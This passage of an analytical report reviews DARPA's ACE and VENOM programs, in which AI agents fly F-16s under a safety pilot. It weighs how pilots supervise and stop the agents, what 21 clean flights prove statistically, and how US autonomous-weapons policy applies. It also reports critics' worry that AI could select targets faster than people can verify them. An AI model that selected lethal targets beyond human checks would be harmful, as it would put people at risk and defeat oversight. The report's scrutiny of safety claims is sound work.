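The commander could still give useful orders in a dogfight if they concerned decisions that allow more time than the next turn, such as which opponent to fight or when to leave. The agent would handle the manoeuvres between orders. According to Aerospace Testing International, uncrewed wingmen may still be some way from joining crewed aircraft in dogfights.

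### VENOM

Pilots may eventually practise commanding agents on the modified F-16s of the Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM) project. DARPA and the Air Force started VENOM under ACE, and several ACE contractors designed the equipment that lets an agent fly the aircraft.

#### The 2022 design

In its February 2022 solicitation, *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) Full-Scale Aircraft TA-4*, DARPA asked for aircraft to support dogfighting and research on trust. The solicitation included options for more aircraft hardware and for connecting autonomy software to an aircraft's mission systems, such as its sensors. DARPA intended these options to support broader autonomy work as well as ACE.

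*DARPA to outfit F-16D jet fighter with artificial intelligence (AI)*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the contractor would modify two F-16Ds, which have two seats, to accept the agents and the cockpit interfaces that other ACE contractors had developed. The design also included overrides for the safety pilot and a "paddle" to connect and disconnect the autonomy. An F-16's paddle is a lever on the control stick, so a pilot can press it without letting go of the stick.

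These features would have helped people supervise and stop the agents. The published description does not mention a way to assign an agent a new target, although other contractors' interfaces might have included one. Defense Daily reports that Lockheed Martin won the resulting contract, worth about $11.7 million before options, with completion expected in December 2023.

#### The flights of 2026

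The design that eventually flew was larger in scope. Svan (2026) reports that VENOM has six modified F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (King, 2026) reports that they first flew in June 2026 to check that the new equipment worked safely, and that an agent took control of one in July.

Aerospace America reported that on that flight, the pilot took off, gave control to the AI and later took it back to land. Svan writes that the AI was in control for most of the flight and that the pilot was ready to take over at any time.

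DARPA calls this arrangement "human on the loop". The pilot can change between human and AI control with one switch. King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, written before the flights, likewise describes a test pilot who can start and stop the autonomy "in real time". None of these accounts describes the pilot changing the agent's target or task while it flies. "On the loop" therefore means here that the pilot supervises the agent and can switch it off, and does not imply that the pilot can command it.

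The engineers also had to limit what the agent could do between those two uses of the switch. King reports that they planned tests in an F-16 simulator to confirm that the autonomy could not exceed its limits, whatever commands it received. They also planned to study how to keep aggressive manoeuvres within what the pilot's body could tolerate. King does not say whether the equipment corrects a dangerous command, blocks it or switches the agent off.

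#### How VENOM differs from the X-62A

Agents on the X-62A flew through its second flight control system. VENOM's equipment instead connects to the flight controls and sensors of a standard F-16 without changing the aircraft's core software, and it includes an automatic throttle so that the agent can control thrust. An agent that works on one VENOM aircraft should therefore be easier to move to other standard F-16s.

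The crews differ too. The X-62A carries a safety pilot and a second person who loads and changes agents. King's 2026 report describes a solo pilot on a VENOM test flight, and accounts of the agent's first flight mention only one pilot. If that pilot was alone, the same person had to start the agent, watch it and be ready to rescue the aircraft. A pilot changing the agent's settings would have less attention for monitoring its flying.

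Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, by then a DARPA program manager, told Aerospace America that agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information, while those on VENOM must use the same sensors as other F-16s. This is true of ACE's dogfights, but Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent on the X-62A later made its 27 interceptions by tracking a live T-38 jet with an infrared sensor.

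The number of aircraft may matter more for directing agents. There is only one X-62A, so it cannot provide a team of agents for someone to command, but VENOM's six F-16s can. Valpiani said the agents would start with dogfighting and one-on-one fights at increasing distances, then move to two against two and four against four.

The last step would make the commander's job much harder. Four aircraft facing four enemies can each be given a target in 256 ways (4 × 4 × 4 × 4), compared with four ways in Lockheed Martin's two-against-two demonstration. Many of the 256 would be poor choices, such as sending all four aircraft after the same enemy, but the commander or a planning system would still have to avoid them.

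These flights are part of a newer DARPA program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR). DARPA writes that AIR's tests "will pave the way" for human pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft, so such command was still a goal in July 2026. The Air Force plans to move the resulting agents to its Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters.

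### Three ways to direct an agent

The flights so far have used three forms of direction, each suited to a different moment. The times in the table are estimates based on the closing speeds discussed earlier.

| Form of direction | What the person must know | How fast it must work | Shown in flight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a set behaviour before the engagement | How the agent is likely to behave in the planned situation | Minutes are usually enough | Yes, when X-62A crews chose agents and test patterns |
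| Assign a task in flight | Where friendly and enemy aircraft are, what the agent can do, and whether it has followed the last order | Seconds at long range, less in a dogfight | Yes for choosing targets, in Lockheed Martin's demonstration; no published example from ACE or VENOM |
| Stop the agent | What safe flying looks like in that situation, and who is in control | About a second or less near another aircraft | Yes for taking back control, including on VENOM; ACE reported no emergency takeovers |

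Assigning a task requires the most knowledge of the battle. A safety pilot can stop an agent that is about to hit the ground without knowing anything about its target. A commander sending an agent after another aircraft has to know which aircraft is hostile, whether another agent is already attacking it, and whether the agent being sent has enough fuel and missiles. Gathering that information takes attention, and pilots in the trust experiments had little to spare even when supervising only one AI.

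The agent must also be able to reject an order or report that it cannot comply. For instance, an order to engage could send an agent with no missiles left into a fight it cannot win. The published accounts of the L-39 test describe touchscreen commands from the battle manager to the agents, but do not explain what the agents could send back.

Removing the pilots from the aircraft would also make it harder to stop an agent. In the L-29s, the person who could take over was sitting at the controls. The commander of an uncrewed aircraft would have to send a stop command by radio, which an enemy might jam. Simply switching the agent off would also be dangerous, because nobody aboard could fly the aircraft. Another program would need to take over and do something people had chosen before take-off, such as breaking off the attack and flying home.

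## How far does the flight record support the program's claims?

When officials publicised the X-62A dogfights in April 2024, they made claims about safety and ethics as well as the success of the test. Kohler, writing for the Air Force, said the aircraft had used dogfighting to "successfully prove using non-deterministic artificial intelligence safely is possible within aerospace". (A non-deterministic system may respond differently to the same situation.) Kendall said the team had also followed American norms for the ethical use of autonomy. DARPA claimed "a foundation for ethical, trusted, human-machine teaming" in civilian and military work.

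The flight record supports these claims. Learned agents first controlled a fighter's flight path in December 2022, and within ten months they were flying nose to nose with crewed F-16s. Officials reported no collisions, training-rule violations or emergency takeovers, and the neural networks did not quickly lose control of the aircraft.

### What 21 clean flights can show

Take the most favourable reading of the record, which is that ACE made 21 flights and no pilot ever had to rescue the aircraft from an agent. (The official statements are narrower than this.) Suppose that each flight has the same chance, p, of needing a rescue, and that one flight does not affect another. The chance of 21 clean flights in a row is then (1 − p)^21. Statisticians often ask how large p could be before such a record had less than a 5% chance of occurring:

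(1 − p)^21 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.13

At 95% confidence, then, the true rate could be as high as 13%, or about one flight in eight. The table shows how often agents with different true rates would produce a clean record.

| True chance of a rescue on each flight | Chance of 21 clean flights |
|---|---|
| 1% | 81% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 13% | 5% |
| 20% | 1% |

The 13% is an upper limit, not a best estimate. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives 1/(21 + 2), or about 4%. The rule assumes that, before seeing any data, every possible rate is equally likely.

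Even this calculation is too simple, because the flights differed. The agents fought virtual opponents in December 2022, so those flights provide little evidence about the risk of hitting a real aircraft. If 12 of the 21 flights were against crewed F-16s, probably a generous guess, the upper limit for that kind of flight is 22%.

The agents also differed, because several developers supplied them and the team changed the software almost daily. If one version flew only three times, its clean record would be compatible with needing a rescue on as many as 63% of flights. Flights by earlier versions still provide some evidence, because a new version usually keeps much of what the old one learned, but DARPA has not published how much the versions had in common.

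On the other hand, counting flights ignores the many test points within each one. With a hypothetical ten test points per flight, the upper limit would be about 1.4% per test point. Counting each test point separately overstates the evidence, though, because ten fights by one agent on one afternoon are less informative than ten fights by that agent in different conditions.

The biggest gap is that the record leaves out automatic safety trips, which officials did not report.

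### Was the agent safe, or the aircraft around it?

The Air Current wrote that the Air Force and DARPA had "sort of" given AI control of the jet, because the conditions were so tightly constrained. Gray, the chief test pilot, said it was "hugely important" that the team had not changed the old safety trips, because he trusted them rather than the agents.

A reader of ACE's public record cannot tell an agent that never comes near a limit in 100 practice fights from one that causes ten safety trips in the same number, provided that both bring the crew home and neither forces the pilot to use the switch.

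Kohler's claim is sound if it means that people can safely fly a learned agent in an aircraft built to contain its mistakes, but the evidence is much weaker if it means that the agents themselves were safe. The best evidence that the agents were safe comes from the nose-to-nose passes, where the known safety trips would not have prevented a collision and a safety pilot might have reacted too slowly. The agents must usually have flown those passes acceptably on their own, although the F-16's pilot could also turn away.

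An agent that is safe only inside the X-62A is also hard to certify for other aircraft. In *Program Aims to Transform AI in Aerospace*, a report on DARPA's video about the program, Wylie noted that no certification pathway existed for machine learning in flight-critical uses. ACE gave regulators an example to study, but not a standard they could use to certify another aircraft.

### What a test aircraft is for

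ACE's defenders can fairly reply that this asks too much of a test program. Test aircraft are meant for finding faults while they are easy to fix. On that view, it was a success when pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively and engineers corrected it. Gray similarly said that dogfighting was "the problem to solve" so that the team could start testing such systems in the air.

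No flight program of this size could have proved the agents safe. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than one flight in 1,000 needs intervention, a team would need about 3,000 flights without one. The X-62A can fly twice a day, so at 250 flying days a year this would take six years, during which the team could not change the software. Flying was also expensive. According to Search, ACE took tens of millions of dollars and hundreds of experts.

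The team also checked the agents against the rules before they flew, in far more simulated fights than it could fly. Someone who had seen those results could reasonably believe that the true rate of rescues was well below 13%, but outsiders have not seen them. The Defense Department said that the team had "pioneered new methods" for training and testing compliance, but it did not publish the pass marks or how often agents failed. The reply is therefore a good defence of how ACE tested its agents, but 21 flights still do not prove that the agents were safe.

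### Aircraft without a safety pilot

The Air Force wants to apply what it learned to uncrewed aircraft. DefenseScoop reports that Kendall has said ACE's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with Collaborative Combat Aircraft. According to Copp, the Air Force was planning in 2024 for more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes, with the first operating by 2028.

Rare faults matter much more in a large fleet. Suppose an agent needs rescuing once in 200 flights. It would have a 90% chance of completing 21 flights without needing a rescue. But if 1,000 aircraft each flew once a day, about five would need rescuing every day, with no pilot aboard to do it.

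Leaving the pilot out also means that a crash would not kill a crew, so the Air Force could reasonably accept more crashes than it would with a crewed jet. That does not justify more risk to the pilot of a crewed fighter flying alongside or to people on the ground.

Some of ACE's results should apply better than others to uncrewed aircraft. Developers can use the same sequence of simulation, hardware tests and flight, and an automatic monitor does not need a pilot to trigger it. The clean record of takeovers applies poorly because it describes an agent, a specially protected aircraft and a safety pilot working together. ACE's flights also did not test the backup program that an uncrewed aircraft would need in place of the pilot.

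According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, Collaborative Combat Aircraft must also take direction from crewed fighters. ACE is not known to have tested this in flight.

### Perfect information and the HAVE HEAT flights

ACE's agents also had an advantage they would lose in war, because the opposing F-16 reported its own position to them. Search, an Air Force test pilot, wrote in 2025 that the X-62A did not yet deal with real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents.

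*Search* lists several kinds of error that real sensors make. A radar warning receiver may report a threat that does not exist. Radar can give ambiguous distances and speeds, and an infrared sensor may lose an aircraft that has little contrast with the sky. An aircraft that loses its GPS signal must estimate its position from its own movements, and the estimate can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more.

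At that rate, the error would reach about 1,200 feet in 15 minutes, which is more than ACE's minimum separation of 1,000 feet. If an agent calculated its distance from the F-16 by comparing the two aircraft's reported positions, that error could make a collision course look like a legal pass. The agents' good record of keeping their distance therefore depended partly on accurate position data.

The HAVE HEAT flights of April 2026 partly addressed this objection. Over eight flights, the agent intercepted a crewed T-38 jet 27 times. The agent's data on the T-38 came from Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, which finds and tracks aircraft by their heat. Lockheed Martin reports that integration and ground tests took three months.

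Kohler told Air & Space Forces Magazine that human operators locked onto the targets in the 2024 dogfight tests, while the agent did this itself in 2026. It is unclear what locking on involved in 2024, since the opponent was already sending its position. Perhaps an operator only chose which aircraft's data the agent would use. Either way, by 2026 the agent's job included finding and tracking the target.

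These flights show that an agent can intercept a real aircraft using a real sensor. They do not show that ACE's agents could have fought without perfect data, for several reasons:

- Lockheed Martin supplied the agent, and it was not one of those that had fought the F-16s.
- An interception is usually easier than a dogfight, and the announcements do not describe the T-38 trying to escape.
- The agent relied on one sensor, and the team has not reported tests with decoys or jamming.
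- Nobody has published the number of attempts. If there were 27, the true failure rate could still be about 10% by the calculation used earlier. If there were 40, the agent failed in about a third of them.

Ron Fehlen, who runs Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, said that the AI had worked "aboard an operational combat aircraft". The X-62A is a research aircraft, although its Legion Pod is an operational sensor. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) gives a more modest account, citing Lockheed Martin's statement that earlier tests relied more heavily on simulated target information.

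The Test Pilot School is adding a radar. The Air Force expects to finish installing it by the end of 2026 and begin more elaborate tests in early 2027. Radar measures distance directly, which an infrared sensor does poorly, so using both should make it easier to test an agent at close range.

Better sensing would not solve the problem of identification. The HAVE HEAT team knew that the T-38 was the target, but in war an agent might track an aircraft perfectly and still attack the wrong one.

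### Did the flights create trust?

DARPA's claim about trusted teaming has the weakest support. DARPA aimed to "build and calibrate trust", but it has published no trust measurements from the X-62A. In the best-documented experiments, aboard the L-29s, a safety pilot probably flew the aircraft in place of the agent.

The flights also did not measure the agents' reliability well enough for anyone to calibrate trust in them. The clean record is compatible with an agent needing rescue on one flight in 100 or on one in ten, and pilots would supervise it very differently depending on which rate they believed.

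DARPA's term "foundation" is modest, however, and in one sense justified. Pilots had good reason not to trust agents that had flown only in simulation. The X-62A let them judge agents flying a real aircraft, though most of the evidence is still secret.

### Human speed and human control

In December 2023, three months after the first dogfights, Kendall told a defence conference that "if a human being is in the loop, you will lose". People could supervise the AI, he added, but "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". Five months later, he flew in the X-62A. Lockheed Martin's announcement of the flight, *USAF Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-piloted X-62A VISTA* (ASDNews, 2024), promoted "AI-enabled autonomous flight with human oversight".

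Both statements can be true, but if they are, the person overseeing a dogfight can do little except watch or stop it, which is far less than a pilot commanding a team would do.

Kendall based his argument on reaction times, saying that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act, while the AI needs a microsecond. The figure for the pilot is reasonable, but the figure for the AI does not fit the agents whose workings are public. PHANG-MAN issued a command every 20 milliseconds, which is 20,000 microseconds, and Falco issued one about every 100 milliseconds. Compared with a pilot who takes 0.3 seconds, PHANG-MAN was about 15 times as fast and Falco about 3 times as fast. The aircraft also takes time to respond to commands from either a pilot or an AI.

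An advantage of a few tenths of a second can still decide a close fight, and a pilot who had to approve each turn would probably lose. But this argument applies only to decisions that must be that fast, not to choosing a target at long range or deciding whether to send the aircraft.

Kendall's argument also assumes that the person intervenes to win. A pilot who discovers that the target is friendly should stop the attack, even if the agent would have won.

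Kendall regarded slow human checks as a way to lose a fight, but critics see danger in a system that is too fast for those checks. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports on a hearing in Washington about the danger that AI will pick targets faster than people can check them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase does not appear in the policy. The main document is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, between ACE's first flights and the dogfights. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon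 system".

The current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It then classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target:

- An *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. It still counts as autonomous if a person can override it.
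- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. It may track the target and decide when to fire.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The table applies these definitions to orders a commander might give an armed version of ACE's agents.

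| Order | Likely category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack that flight of four aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any aircraft of a certain type | Autonomous | Yes |
| Keep enemy aircraft out of this area | Autonomous | Yes, unless it qualifies as local defence under supervision |

Lockheed Martin's battle manager gave orders of the first kind. An armed aircraft that could accept only such orders would probably not need the senior review, even though the AI would choose when to fire. The broader orders that would let one pilot command many aircraft are the most likely to require that review.

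The directive excludes unarmed platforms, and the X-62A's weapons in ACE were simulated. Its flights were also research, well before formal development of a weapon. They therefore probably did not need the senior review, so the flights do not show that an ACE agent passed it.

The X-62A had some of the features that the directive requires of weapons, including clear ways for its crew to start and stop an agent. The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can reprogram an AI system quickly to correct unintended behaviour. ACE's rapid software changes weaken the statistical case for any one agent, but they are good evidence that a team can make such changes quickly.

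A weapon must also stop or ask for more instructions if it cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. ACE has provided less evidence on this requirement, and DARPA has not described an agent doing either.

### How far "ethical" goes

The directive includes the principles the Defense Department adopted in 2020 that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These are probably among the "American norms" that Kendall had in mind, though he did not name them.

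The X-62A satisfies "governable" best, since that principle requires the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. "Traceable," which requires methods and data that the relevant staff can audit, is harder to judge from outside because DARPA may have kept good internal records without publishing them.

None of this shows that an agent can make an ethical decision about using force. DARPA has a separate program, ASIMOV, to work out how to evaluate whether autonomous weapons can comply with human ethical norms. The program's manager, T. J. Klausutis, told DARPA that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA has hired seven contractors to work on the problem.

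If DARPA does not yet know how to test for ethical behaviour in this wider sense, ACE cannot have passed such a test. "Safe and well supervised" would have described the flights more accurately than "ethical".

### The critics' case

Critics of autonomous weapons object to the policy itself. Human Rights Watch (2023) agrees that obeying the laws of war requires human judgment, so it criticises both versions of the directive for not making clear what "appropriate levels" of that judgment are. A commander who approves each target and one who approves a whole mission could both claim to meet the standard.

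There are other ways around the safeguards. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Human Rights Watch adds that the United States would lose exclusive control over any such weapons it exported.

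In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment from experience, starting with a 27-hour firefight that Ramos's Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009. The title refers to a mistake that people made, so the defence of human judgment cannot depend on people always being right. A better defence is that a person can notice that something about the situation is wrong and can answer for the decision afterwards.

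After his flight, Kendall was willing to let the AI decide whether to launch weapons. The critics can use this as an example of how trust can spread to a task that the flights did not test.

Defenders of the policy can reasonably argue that its wording should be flexible because one fixed level of human involvement would not suit every situation. A ship's crew under missile attack cannot approve every shot, while a pilot attacking at long range may have time to check a target. CSIS also calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous". But a flexible standard depends on the people who apply it, and the public cannot check their decisions if those decisions stay secret. The critics' case is strongest against agents that select their own targets and much weaker against the arrangement DARPA first described, in which the agent flies and a person chooses whom to fight.

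CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. Some Democrats in Congress fear that the administration wants to weaken safety protocols and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

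Five days after the memorandum, a Senate committee finished a draft defence bill that would put more specific rules into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that systems would need ways for a person to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The military would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, the kinds of event missing from ACE's public accounts. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the weapons work as intended, but the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
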